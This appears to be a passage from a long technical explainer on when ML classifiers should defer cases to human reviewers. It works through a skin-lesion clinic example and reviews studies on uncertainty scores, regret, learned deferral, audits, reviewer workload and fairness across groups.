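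Comparing each model with the ideal curve for its own accuracy is fairer. If a model has overall accuracy a and answers a fraction c of inputs, its ideal accuracy on those answers is a/c, capped at 1. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) divides the gap between the real and ideal curves into five sources: randomness in the labels, a model that fits the task poorly, bad ranking of inputs by uncertainty, chance variation in small samples, and practical problems such as distribution shift. Better uncertainty estimates mainly improve the ranking, so a large gap doesn't prove that the estimates are bad.

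The most direct test keeps the answers fixed and changes only the score. A clinic can take the ensemble's averaged answers and rank the same cases by the entropy of the average, the width of the credal set, and the confidence of a single network. All three curves start at the same accuracy, so any difference comes from the ranking. If the set's width does no better than the other scores, it isn't helping the trigger catch errors, though the ensemble may still be worth running for its answers. To check whether those answers justify the extra computation, the clinic would also need to compare the ensemble with a larger single network that uses about as much.

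### Students' answers and retinal vessels

In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) applied the ranking test to models that predict whether a student will answer the next mathematics question correctly. They used three network designs, each right about 72% of the time. For every prediction, they ran the network 100 times with dropout and measured the variance of the outputs. Handing the most uncertain 20% of predictions to a teacher raised accuracy on the rest by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The error rate among the predictions handed over was 1.45 to 1.60 times that of the rest.

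Those two findings are forms of the same modest result. With an overall error rate of about 28%, the ratios mean that the models were wrong on 37% to 40% of the predictions they handed to the teacher. Those cases made up 20% of the total and contained 27% to 29% of the errors, compared with 20% for a random choice. An ideal ordering would have raised accuracy by 18 points, but no real score could come close to that if students' answers are partly a matter of chance.

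Even among the hardest quarter of questions, the predictions handed over were wrong 2.3 to 2.5 times as often as the rest, so the score did more than pick out hard questions. A standard statistical model of question difficulty and student ability improved AUROC only about a fifth as much as the score did. But Mitton and colleagues did not compare the score with the networks' plain confidence or with a deep ensemble, and they used only one random seed, so the study can't show that the 100 runs were necessary. The single threshold also spread the teachers' work unevenly, with 15% to 18% of predictions handed over for students in Years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% for those in Years 9 to 11.

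In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026), the choice of rule had a large effect with one source of uncertainty and little with another. The task was to mark which pixels in a photograph of the retina belong to blood vessels. One source was 30 runs with dropout, and the other was disagreement between six flipped or rotated copies of the same photograph. Each source was combined with three rules. The first applies one threshold to all photographs, and the second hands over the most uncertain 25% of pixels in each photograph. The third multiplies the uncertainty u by a factor that is largest when the vessel probability p is near 0.5:

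score = u × (1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|)

If two pixels both have an uncertainty of 0.05, the one with a vessel probability of 0.52 scores 0.048 and the one with a probability of 0.92 scores 0.008. The third rule therefore hands over the first pixel before the second.

| Source and rule | Pixels handed over | Error rate on the rest | Share of errors handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, one threshold | 33.4% | 4.84% | 51% |
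| Dropout, 25% per photograph | 25.0% | 3.79% | 57% |
| Dropout, combined score | 10.9% | 3.37% | 54% |
| Rotated copies, one threshold | 13.2% | 2.87% | 61% |
| Rotated copies, 25% per photograph | 25.0% | 1.31% | 85% |
| Rotated copies, combined score | 12.1% | 2.88% | 60% |

The last column follows from the other two and the overall error rates, which were 6.58% with dropout and 6.40% with rotated copies. With dropout, the combined score caught slightly more errors than the single threshold while handing over a third as many pixels. With rotated copies, it made almost no difference. The rule with the highest figure, 85%, also handed over about twice as many pixels as the other two, so the table can't show whether it would do best at the same workload.

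The formulas for disagreement may explain part of this pattern. Maganti used mutual information for dropout and variance for the rotated copies, so comparing the two sources also means comparing two formulas. When disagreement is small, the variance is roughly the mutual information multiplied by 2p(1 − p), so variance gives less weight to confident pixels, much as the combined score does. The test set was also small, at 20 photographs, and the thresholds came from only four others.

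Maganti's results also show that a more accurate method can be worse at finding its own errors. An ensemble of five networks marked the vessels slightly more accurately than the method using rotated copies, but its AUROC for finding wrong pixels was 0.833, compared with 0.881 for the rotated copies.

Calibration did not improve the ranking. Maganti tried temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one constant, and the AUROC stayed exactly the same for both sources. Rabanser likewise concludes that calibration alone can't fix ranking errors. Temperature scaling never changes which label comes first. With more than two labels, it can change the order of the cases, but the new order isn't always better. In the ImageNet benchmark, it lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.927 to 0.914.

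### When the inputs change

New kinds of input can make the threshold unsuitable, the ranking less accurate, or both. Developers usually set the threshold from held-out cases, for instance so that the most uncertain 20% exceed it. In the ten-case example, the model hands over two lesions to a human at a threshold of 0.45. If a new camera adds 0.15 to every score, the model hands over four at the same threshold. If the camera lowers every score by 0.20, it hands over none. Neither shift changes the ranking, so the AUROC stays at 0.71.

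The clinic can correct this kind of change without new labels by resetting the threshold so that 20% of recent cases again go to the doctors. That restores the doctors' workload but not necessarily the old error rate, since the model may make more mistakes with the new camera. A rule that always hands over a fixed share, like Maganti's 25% per photograph, has the same weakness, because it keeps the workload steady even when the model has become less certain about everything.

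Only some methods' uncertainty rankings remain useful on data from new sources. Maganti applied the retinal model to two other collections without retraining it. The overlap between its markings and the experts' fell by 6.5 percentage points, but the AUROC for finding wrong pixels stayed above 0.83. On the tissue images from new clinics, CreDRO's ranking was still useful, but Credal Deep Ensembles tended to rate correct predictions as more uncertain than wrong ones. No threshold can fix this, because handing over more cases lowers the accuracy on the rest.

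A change is hardest to notice when it makes the model both more confident and more often wrong, as could happen if a clinic began to see many pale melanomas like the one in Case 3. The share of cases handed over would then stay level or fall, and the clinic's daily figures would look normal. To detect the problem, the clinic would need biopsy results for some of the lesions the model labelled without asking.

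## Testing whether it finds the cases a human can put right

A trigger can catch many of the model's errors and still do little good, because the doctor may be wrong about the same lesions. In Case 1, the lesion is almost as hard for her to label as it is for the model. In Case 3, the model is confident and wrong, so the trigger doesn't send the lesion to anyone who could correct the error. The tests in the previous section measure accuracy only on the cases the model keeps, not on those it hands over. Suppose a model gets 130 of 1,000 lesions wrong, and two triggers each send 200 lesions to a doctor.

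| | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors among the 200 | 100 | 60 |
| Doctor's errors on the 200 | 90 | 15 |
| Error rate on the 800 the model keeps | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| Errors by model and doctor together | 120 | 85 |

An accuracy-rejection curve favours trigger A, but patients do better with trigger B. Most of the lesions that A picks are hard for everybody.

Measuring this directly requires knowing how well a person would do on every test case, which few data sets include. Regret is a partial substitute. It is the part of the model's expected loss that a predictor with the true probabilities would avoid.

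### Ranking cases by regret

Paplhám and colleagues built a benchmark from image collections in which many people had labelled each image. They treated the spread of those labels as the true distribution, so they could calculate the regret of every prediction. They then ranked the images by an uncertainty score and measured the average regret on the images kept at each answer rate.

Two images from their paper show how this differs from catching errors. On the first, people split evenly between cat and dog, and the model predicts the same split. Its expected log loss is 0.69 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and none of it is regret. On the second, everyone says cat, but the model gives cat a probability of only 0.55. Its expected loss is 0.60 nats, and all of it is regret. A trigger based on expected loss sends people the evenly split image first, while one based on regret first sends the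 image they all label cat.

A clinic might want to limit both quantities. Suppose it wants the highest answer rate that keeps both the average loss and the average regret on answered cases below set limits. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule answers a case when

(1 − λ) × A + λ × E ≤ threshold

Here A is the true aleatoric part of the expected loss, E is the true regret and λ is between 1/2 and 1. The proof is simplest when the limits apply to totals. It puts a price on each limit, u for loss and v for regret. Answering a case adds one answer and uses up u × (A + E) + v × E, so the system should answer when

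u × A + (u + v) × E < 1

Dividing by 2u + v makes the two weights add up to 1, with λ = (u + v) / (2u + v). λ is 1/2 when only the limit on loss matters (v = 0), which gives Chow's rule, and rises to 1 when only the limit on regret matters. Regret never gets less weight than the aleatoric part because it counts towards both limits. For the two images above, the order reverses when λ passes about 0.54. Limits on averages need an extra step, but the rule has the same form.

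Regret can differ from the benefit of asking a real person. Suppose 60% of people call an image a cat and 40% a dog, and the model says dog. If the loss counts wrong labels, the regret is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. But two randomly chosen people disagree about this image 48% of the time, so asking one person lowers the expected error by only 0.12, from 0.60 to 0.48. If the model says cat, the regret is zero, and asking one person raises the expected error from 0.40 to 0.48. Asking a doctor who has information beyond the photograph can bring a benefit larger than the regret, as in the earlier biopsy example.

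Regret also depends on the choice of loss. If the true probability of cat is 0.9 and the model gives it 0.55, the regret is 0.29 nats with the log loss but zero with a loss that counts only wrong labels, because the model already picks the best label. A clinic that acts only on the label gains nothing from asking a human about this case.

### Fourteen methods, none of them credal

The benchmark compared fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, eight smaller image collections, and APPA-REAL, a set of face images with many guesses of each person's age. The methods included a deep ensemble, two kinds of ensemble that need less computation, dropout, several approximate Bayesian networks and three evidential classifiers. None was a credal-set method, although the software library that Paplhám and colleagues used contains several. They scored their five-network ensemble by standard measures such as mutual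 information, though they could also have built a credal set from it. Their results therefore don't show whether the width of a credal set is better than those measures at finding regret.

The results do weaken the argument for credal methods that rests on their clearest gains so far, which are in detecting unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking of methods by regret correlated at only 0.18 with their ranking on unfamiliar images that resemble the training ones, and at 0.04 with their ranking on very different images. Regret rankings from different random seeds correlated at 0.93, so random variation in training doesn't explain the low correlations. The median correlation was 0.21 on the smaller collections with stable rankings, and the correlations were higher on the faces, at 0.64 and 0.47. In theory the rankings should differ, because the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs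 is the ratio of two input densities, which doesn't depend on the labels, and an unfamiliar photograph can be easy to classify.

A few rows from CIFAR-10H show how much the measures can differ. DDU scores an image by how common its internal features were in training. SWAG combines snapshots of one network from late in its training.

| Method | AUROC, similar unfamiliar images | Ordering by regret (0 = ideal, 1 = random) | Average regret left (nats) | Accuracy |
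|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential classifier | 0.861 | 0.153 | 0.814 | 90.3% |
| SWAG | 0.822 | 0.246 | 0.112 | 90.0% |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.438 | 0.156 | 95.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 | 0.478 | 0.136 | 95.9% |

The evidential classifier was the best of the fourteen at ranking images by its own regret, but it had the most regret left on the images it didn't refer to a human. Its probabilities were so far from the annotators' that even excellent ranking couldn't make up for the difference. A clinic should therefore check the remaining regret as well as the ranking.

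The results for the loss that counts wrong labels are less favourable to disagreement-based triggers. Ranking by the deep ensemble's epistemic estimate scored 0.347, while ranking by its total uncertainty scored 0.066. With one of the dropout networks, the figures were 0.868 and 0.100. The formula probably explains much of this, because for this loss the epistemic estimate is zero whenever all the networks favour the same label. Most images therefore tie and are ranked in random order.

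Total uncertainty also had an advantage on this collection, because regret made up 69% of the expected log loss and the two ranked the images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. In that case, a test of how well a method catches errors gives nearly the same result as a test of how well it finds regret. The two tests gave different results on the Treeversity#6 collection when the networks trained on the full spread of human labels. Regret fell to 23% of the expected loss, and the correlation between the two rankings of methods fell to 0.25. A clinic with many lesions like Case 1 would be closer to that situation.

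Separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates should be most useful there, since the theorem needs both. Paplhám and colleagues measured each method's gap from the best possible trade-offs between answer rate, loss and regret, on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is random. Compared with a method's best single estimate, the best weighted sum of its two estimates reduced the gap by a median of 9% across methods on Treeversity#6 and 4% on another collection, Pig. The remaining gaps were 0.28 and 0.40. Even these small gains are optimistic, because they chose the weights on the same images they used for scoring.

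### When asking means buying a label

In active learning, the system asks people to label training examples and then retrains on the answers. Developers often use this to test estimates of epistemic uncertainty, on the theory that labels help most where the model lacks knowledge.

Hofman and colleagues compared uncertainty scores with margin sampling, which picks the cases with the smallest gap between the two highest probabilities. On two tabular data sets, no method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, and most didn't beat an ordinary network that picked cases to label at random. Total uncertainty consistently did better than epistemic uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, deep and credal ensembles beat the ordinary network, but mainly because they predicted better. They matched the ordinary network with margin sampling even when their own cases were picked at random.

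True regret also did badly, so poor estimates of regret can't be the whole explanation. Paplhám and colleagues used true regret to choose labels on seven real image collections, and a standard score from the same network did better in 79 of 81 comparisons. With one training label per image, choosing by true regret was worse than choosing at random in every run on six of the seven collections. On Pig, average accuracy was 47.7% with true regret, 51.0% with random choice and 51.3% with the best standard score. The exception was the faces, where true regret beat random choice for all fourteen methods.

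The value of a training label depends on how much it improves predictions on other cases. An unusual lesion may have high regret even though labeling it would barely improve predictions for later patients, but asking the doctor is still worthwhile for the patient who has it. Active-learning results are therefore weak evidence for or against an ask trigger. A clinic that retrains on its doctors' answers may need one rule for deciding when to ask about current patients and another for choosing training labels.

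### When one kind of error is much worse

A single epistemic score doesn't show which label the networks disagree about. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide it among the labels:

C(k) = variance of label k's probability / (2 × average probability of label k)

The formula comes from a quadratic approximation of the entropy near the average prediction, and the values of C for each class add up to roughly the mutual information. In Case 2, C is 0.15 nats for benign, 0.17 for monitor and 0 for malignant. The total is 0.32 nats, or 0.46 bits, close to the exact mutual information of 0.43 bits. A trigger based on the malignant value alone wouldn't send Case 2 to a human.

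In Case 6, a new lesion, the five networks give malignant probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.14. The average is 0.04, as in Case 2, but here one network may have detected a sign of malignancy. The variance is only 0.003, about 1/50 of the variance for benign in Case 2, because a probability near zero has little room to vary. Dividing by the average partly corrects for this, giving malignant a C of 0.04, about a quarter of the benign value in Case 2.

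Toure and Stephens tested the idea on photographs of the retina from people with diabetes. They counted the two most severe of four grades as critical and ran a Bayesian network 30 times on each image. The model kept some of the critical cases, and the table shows what share of these it labelled as safe. The area averages this share over answer rates, so lower is better in both columns.

| Score | Critical cases missed at an 80% answer rate | Area |
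|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 40.1% | 0.604 |
| Mutual information | 33.9% | 0.436 |
| Highest variance of a critical grade | 37.9% | 0.606 |
| Highest C of a critical grade | 30.2% | 0.285 |

Targeting the critical grades clearly helped, but the best targeted score depended on the network. With dropout, C was hardly better than mutual information, at 0.419 against 0.425. The best score with dropout, at 0.197, was one that rises when repeated runs shift probability between a safe grade and a critical one. That score was also the best with a five-network ensemble, at 0.223 against 0.390 for C, but it was worse with the original Bayesian network, at 0.416.

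The comparison omits an obvious baseline, the version of Chow's rule that weights some errors more heavily than others. That rule uses only the average probabilities and would also hand over images with a substantial chance of a critical grade. So the gain over entropy may come largely from paying attention to the critical grades, which doesn't require an epistemic score. Even with the best score in the table, the model mislabelled 30% of the critical cases it kept, too many for it to work unsupervised.

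### Gaps between groups

Handing over uncertain cases can improve average accuracy while making the model worse for some patients. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 lesions are dark and 100 are pale, and that the model hands over 200:

| | All | Dark | Pale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before handing over | 87% | 90% | 60% |
| Lesions handed over | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| Model right on those | 125 | 100 | 25 |
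| Accuracy on the rest | 93% | 97% | 50% |

The model assigns high confidence to its mistakes on pale lesions, so most of the pale lesions it hands over are ones it had classified correctly. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), by Jones and colleagues, found this pattern in real classifiers and called it insidious because average results look good. Handing over cases still worked well for models that were already equally accurate on every group. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, connects the problem to spurious correlations, such as a network learning to treat pale lesions as benign. It also reports the remedy Jones and colleagues used, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss.

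Later studies point to similar risks, though not in every application. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), abstaining on uncertain cases made income predictions more accurate, but false-negative rates differed between groups by up to 0.4, with the largest gap between white men and black women. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so deferring uncertain cases to people is not neutral between groups. By contrast, Mitton and colleagues found that their model of students' answers handed over similar shares of predictions, 19% to 22%, for female students, male students and those of unspecified gender. Similar handover rates don't guarantee similar error rates on the predictions the model keeps.

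*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) therefore reports the highest error rate of any group on the cases the model answers, together with the gap between the overall answer rate and the lowest answer rate of any group. In the lesion example, these are 50% and 10 percentage points. The gap shows when a group has a low error rate simply because the model refuses nearly all of its cases. The study reports a group's error rate only if the model answered at least 25 of its images. Even then the uncertainty is large, since three errors in 25 answers are consistent with a true error rate from about 4% to 30%.

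Separate thresholds for each group can even out the workload, but they don't help when the ranking within a group is wrong. If the clinic lowered the threshold for pale lesions, it might send the doctor more of the ones the model had right. It would do better to send all pale lesions to the doctor until it has a better model. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes a method that abstains only when the evidence rules out every fixed answer for a subgroup. Small subgroups get their answers from the larger groups they belong to, so the method doesn't abstain on them merely because they are small. That could be dangerous for pale melanomas, because the network learned its mistaken rule from the larger group.

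The person who takes over also affects the gap. Mozannar and Sontag simulated tweet moderation and measured how much more often the system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The difference was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 when a confidence rule divided the tweets between them. With an expert who made more mistakes on the other tweets, the combined difference was 0.151. A clinic therefore has to measure the gap for the whole system. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions could also use uncertainty as an excuse to defer on people they would rather not serve.

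### Learning from the doctor's decisions

Instead of setting a threshold on uncertainty, a clinic can train a network to predict when the doctor will do better. Mozannar and Sontag's method adds one output, "defer", to the ordinary labels and applies softmax to all of them. For a training case with true label y, the loss is

loss = −log p(y) − d × log p(defer)

where d is 1 if the doctor was right and 0 if she was wrong. Her correct decisions raise the output for deferring, and her mistakes leave only the pressure to learn the label. If the doctor is right with probability h, the ideal output for each label is its true probability divided by 1 + h, and the ideal output for deferring is h / (1 + h). The system defers when that output is the highest, which happens when the doctor is more likely to be right than the model's best label.

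With the doctor's invented error rates from earlier, h is 0.55 in Case 1 and 0.90 in Cases 2 and 3. In Case 2, the ideal output is 0.26 for benign and 0.47 for deferring, so the system defers. It also defers in Case 1, where the outputs are 0.32 for benign and 0.35 for deferring, though a charge of 5 per question would again make answering and deferring tie. In Case 3, if the estimate of 0.95 for benign were correct, the outputs would be 0.50 for benign and 0.47 for deferring, so the system would answer.

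This method can find cases that no uncertainty score would pick out. If doctors usually order a biopsy for lesions like Case 1 and get 90% of them right, the network can learn to defer on them even though more training on photographs wouldn't reduce its uncertainty. The network can also concentrate on the cases where the doctor is weak. A simple model was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on artificial data than a rule based on confidence when it was trained with a version of the loss that gives less weight to labels the expert gets right.

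The drawback is that standard training needs the doctor's decision, or at least whether it was right, for every training case. Mozannar and Sontag tried to reduce this requirement on CIFAR-10 by using human labels for only 5,000 images. A second model learned from those images when people make mistakes and filled in the missing information for the rest. The combined system was right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.1% for the confidence rule. But it asked a human about 48% of the images, more than twice the confidence rule's 21%.

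That confidence rule is stronger than a simple threshold. It uses one network trained to label images and another trained to predict whether the expert will be right, and goes with whichever is more confident. Like learned deferral, it therefore needs expert data. Learned deferral had the largest advantage over it when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew half the classes, learned deferral reached 70.1% accuracy and the confidence rule reached 62.3%. On the tweets, the two were nearly equal, at 92.9% and 92.4% with one of the simulated experts.

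These comparisons date from 2020, and none included a credal set. The CIFAR-10 experiments also used deliberately limited networks. The conformal rule in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) is a newer alternative to learned deferral, but a fair comparison would use the same network, doctors and number of questions for both.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that losses of this type, used to learn deferral, can fit the training data poorly even when theory guarantees the right answer in the ideal case. The paper's method chooses a person and a source of extra information together, by minimising the sum of the expected loss and the fees. Suppose each error in Case 1 costs 100, a question costs 5 and a biopsy costs 20. The model's expected cost is 50 and the doctor's is 45 + 5 = 50. If a biopsy cuts her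 error rate to 10%, her expected cost with it is 10 + 5 + 20 = 35, the lowest of the three.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, object that standard training assumes a fixed group of experts who are always available. Their system keeps learning after deployment, but it finds out only whether the action it chose was right. If it always chose the action that looked best, it might never discover that an expert would have done better, so it makes some choices at random.

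### Errors that all the networks share

No measure of disagreement can single out the lesion in Case 3, and adding members to the ensemble helps only if at least one of them learns a different rule. Learned deferral can help if its training data include enough pale melanomas with biopsy results, but data that lack a kind of case cannot show that the doctor does better on it.

The clinic is unlikely to spot the problem in its daily records, because it seldom learns the true diagnosis of lesions that the model confidently calls benign. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a similar gap, in which decision-makers see outcomes only for the people they accept. Judging fairness from those people alone can be misleading, and using a model to fill in the missing outcomes adds that model's errors.

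The simplest remedy is a random audit, in which the clinic checks a fixed share of the cases the model would have handled alone, however certain the model is. In the earlier group of 1,000 lesions that all received a 0.95 probability of being benign, 20 were malignant. An audit of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of those 20. If it finds exactly one, the estimated rate is 2%, but the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 10%. A clinic has to audit about 150 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error when errors occur in 2% of cases.

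Choosing some audits by group makes better use of them. Forty of those lesions were pale, and they included 16 of the 20 cancers, so checking all 40 would find those 16. The clinic can do this only if it already suspects that pale lesions are a problem, so it should also keep some purely random audits. When groups have different chances of being audited, each audited case has to be weighted by the inverse of its chance, so a case with a 5% chance counts as 20 and one with a 50% chance counts as 2.

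The random choices in the method of Dang and colleagues serve a similar purpose, but a clinic shouldn't copy them directly, because a random choice in a clinic should only ever add a check. Their system spreads its random choices over all the available actions, including the labels. With three labels and one doctor, an exploration rate of 8% would send the doctor 2% of the cases the model would otherwise answer, and give another 4% a label that the model considers worse.

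An audit also needs better evidence than the photograph, since a dermatologist who sees only the image in Case 3 may well call the lesion benign too. A biopsy would give a definite diagnosis, but it is hard to justify for a random sample of apparently harmless lesions. Examining the patients in person and following them up is slower, but it can reveal errors that the networks and the people reading the photographs both make.

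## Fitting the trigger to the people who answer

Even a well-chosen trigger is useful only if people have time to review the cases it sends. Suppose a screening service receives 10,000 cases a day, its model gets 500 wrong, and its staff can review 800. The trigger sends them the 800 cases with the highest uncertainty scores. How many of the 500 errors the staff see depends on how much more often the model is wrong on those cases than on the rest.

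### Eight hundred reviews a day

Let e be the model's error rate on the 9,200 cases it keeps, and suppose its error rate on the 800 it sends is r times as high. The errors must add up to 500:

800 × r × e + 9,200 × e = 500

Solving for e gives the number that reach a reviewer:

errors seen = 800 × r × e = 500 × 800r / (800r + 9,200)

If r is 5, reviewers see 500 × 4,000 / 13,200, or about 152 errors a day. If r is 1.5, they see about 58, only 18 more than the 40 they would see with random selection, where r is 1. A ratio of 1.5 isn't unusually low, since the models of students' answers that Mitton and colleagues tested had ratios of 1.45 to 1.60.

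Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they correct 90% of the model's errors that they see, but change 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. As in the earlier examples, an error costs 100 and a review costs 5.

| Per day | Random choice | r = 1.5 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors seen | 40 | 58 | 152 |
| Errors corrected | 36 | 52 | 136 |
| Right answers spoiled | 38 | 37 | 32 |
| Net errors removed | −2 | 15 | 104 |
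| Loss avoided | −200 | 1,500 | 10,400 |
| Cost of 800 reviews | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Net gain | −4,200 | −2,500 | 6,400 |

When r is 1.5, the reviews cost more than they save. Perfect reviewers would turn that loss into a gain of about 1,800, so a service with a weak trigger needs very good reviewers.

The same figures can be used to decide which cases are worth sending. If the model is wrong with probability q, a review avoids an average loss of 100 × [0.90q − 0.05(1 − q)], which is more than 5 when q is above about 10.5%. If only 500 cases a day are above that level, the service should send only those and leave the other 300 reviews unused.

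When decisions can wait until evening, the software can sort the day's cases and send the top 800. If it has to decide as each case arrives, it needs a threshold based on recent scores. Setting the threshold so that 8% of recent cases exceed it sends 800 on an average day, but more than 800 on about half of all days. If cases arrive independently, reducing that share to 7.55% keeps the number within 800 on about 95% of days. Real workloads vary more than that, so past daily counts are a better guide than this calculation.

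Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, set their thresholds under a cap of this kind. Their model detects animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, and it defers when its score falls between two thresholds. They searched for the pair of thresholds that made the model and people most accurate together at an acceptable deferral rate, which they set at 1%. Of about 150,000 test images, the model deferred 1,297. It was right on 57.7% of those and 97.8% of the rest, so r was about 19. Because the model deferred so few images, they contained only about one in seven of its errors.

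Bondi and colleagues estimate that people would spend about 3 hours a month on the deferred images, compared with 302 hours to check all 109,000. The 302-hour figure assumes ten seconds for every image, although they allow only one second for easy ones. At one second each, checking every image would take about 30 hours, which is still about ten times as long as checking only the deferred ones.

### Sharing cases among reviewers

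When each reviewer can take only a limited number of cases, giving every case to the best person available can be a mistake. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one case. Ana has a 95% chance of getting the first case right and a 90% chance on the second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. If the software gives Ana the first case because she is better at it, Ben has to take the second, and the expected number of right decisions is 1.55. Giving Ben the first case and Ana the second raises it to 1.80.

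*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that finds such swaps for teams of fraud analysts. One model estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent. A second uses the case and an analyst's identity to estimate the chance that this analyst will judge it correctly. This second model can learn from records in which only one analyst decided each case, the kind most organisations have. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, keeping every analyst within a set workload limit.

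Alves and colleagues tested the system on a million artificial bank-account applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent, with nine simulated analysts. In one typical scenario, the system's errors cost 3.40 per 100 flagged applications, compared with 3.63 when each application went to the best analyst who could still take cases, 4.0 with random assignment and 4.58 with the classifier alone. The average saving across six scenarios was 8.4%, but the system did no better than random assignment in one of them, where the second model couldn't predict which analysts would be right. The analysts and the classifier also had to take roughly equal shares, so the test shows the value of choosing who gets each case but not the value of choosing how many cases to defer.

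Such a system can make good analysts look bad, because the best analyst may get all the hardest cases. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and shows whether anyone's performance has changed.

### When cases arrive together

A threshold based on daily totals doesn't account for when cases arrive. Over an eight-hour day, 800 reviews is 100 an hour. If 400 of the cases arrive in the first hour, 300 are still waiting at the end of it, and the last of them waits another three hours.

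Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include the delay in the cost of asking. Their system groups a language model's answers by confidence level and defers when

(1 − accuracy at that level) × cost of an error > cost of a review + expected cost of extra waiting

In the main simulations, one question arrived per round, and the experts could finish a case in 35% of rounds. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. With these values, the formulas tell the system to defer in the last round when accuracy is below 69% if no cases are waiting, but only when it is below 35% if four are waiting. The threshold never exceeds 69% in earlier rounds either, because a new case can also delay later ones.

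The system starts without the accuracies and estimates them only from the cases it defers. If the first few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be right, a system that uses their average may stop deferring cases at that level and never correct its overestimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so the system keeps deferring cases until it has enough evidence.

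They tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. The language model answered each question 20 times, and the agreement among its answers was used as its confidence level. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. When all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time with the larger of two models and 68% with the smaller. Over 100,000 questions, a system that treated the agreement rate as the accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the learning method. On the mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative, that system did about as well as the main version of the learning method.

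These tests used a simulated queue and experts who were always right. Asking less when reviewers are busy is sensible for routine questions, but for possible cancers, a busy afternoon is a reason to add staff. Otherwise, the clinic would accept answers that it would have checked on a quieter morning.

### Reviewers who get tired

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If a similar change in the screening service raised the share of right answers that reviewers spoil by 11 percentage points, from 5% to 16%, the net number of errors removed at an r of 5 would fall from 104 to 33. The reviews would then cost more than they saved.

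Mou and colleagues extend the "defer" output from the previous section so that it depends on time as well as on the case. One version of their method has a separate "defer" output for each position in a work session. The other uses a recurrent network, which stores information from earlier cases and takes as input whether the expert's recent answers were right.

They compared both versions with a system that ignores time. On CIFAR-10, where simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators, the recurrent version raised the combined accuracy of people and model by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. The gains were similar with the annotators' actual answers, although the smallest was within the margin of error. On chest X-rays, the AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836 for general cases and from 0.774 to 0.806 for emergency cases. The simulated radiologist's fatigue was an exaggerated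 version of what another study had measured in trainees over a working week, so the gains in a real department would probably be smaller. On hate speech, with invented patterns of drift, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Without feedback on the expert's recent answers, the recurrent version lost at most 0.36 points. A clinic might therefore get much of the benefit by sending doctors fewer cases late in a shift or scheduling more breaks, without tracking each doctor's record. Feedback helped more when an expert departed from the usual pattern. But a system that has nearly stopped deferring to a tired doctor gets little evidence that she has recovered, and meanwhile the model handles more cases unchecked. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers.

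### What people do with a deferred case

Calculations like these usually assume that people judge a deferred case as they would any other. Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 people recruited online, who each looked for animals in 80 of the deferred photographs. With each photograph, participants saw the model's prediction, a message that the model had deferred, both, or neither. The model was right on exactly half of the photographs selected for the test.

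Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect the message made people concentrate harder, but they did not record response times. Seeing the prediction reduced accuracy overall. On photographs the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions.

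The experiment also shows that people may add little on hard cases. When participants couldn't see the prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. The model was right on 57.7% of the images it deferred. If people performed at the same rates on those images, they would be right on about 60%, only about two percentage points more than the model. Trained volunteers might do better than people who had just learned the task.

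A newer trial found that deferral can change the kind of mistake people make. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half saw every prediction, while the other half saw "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to be harmful.

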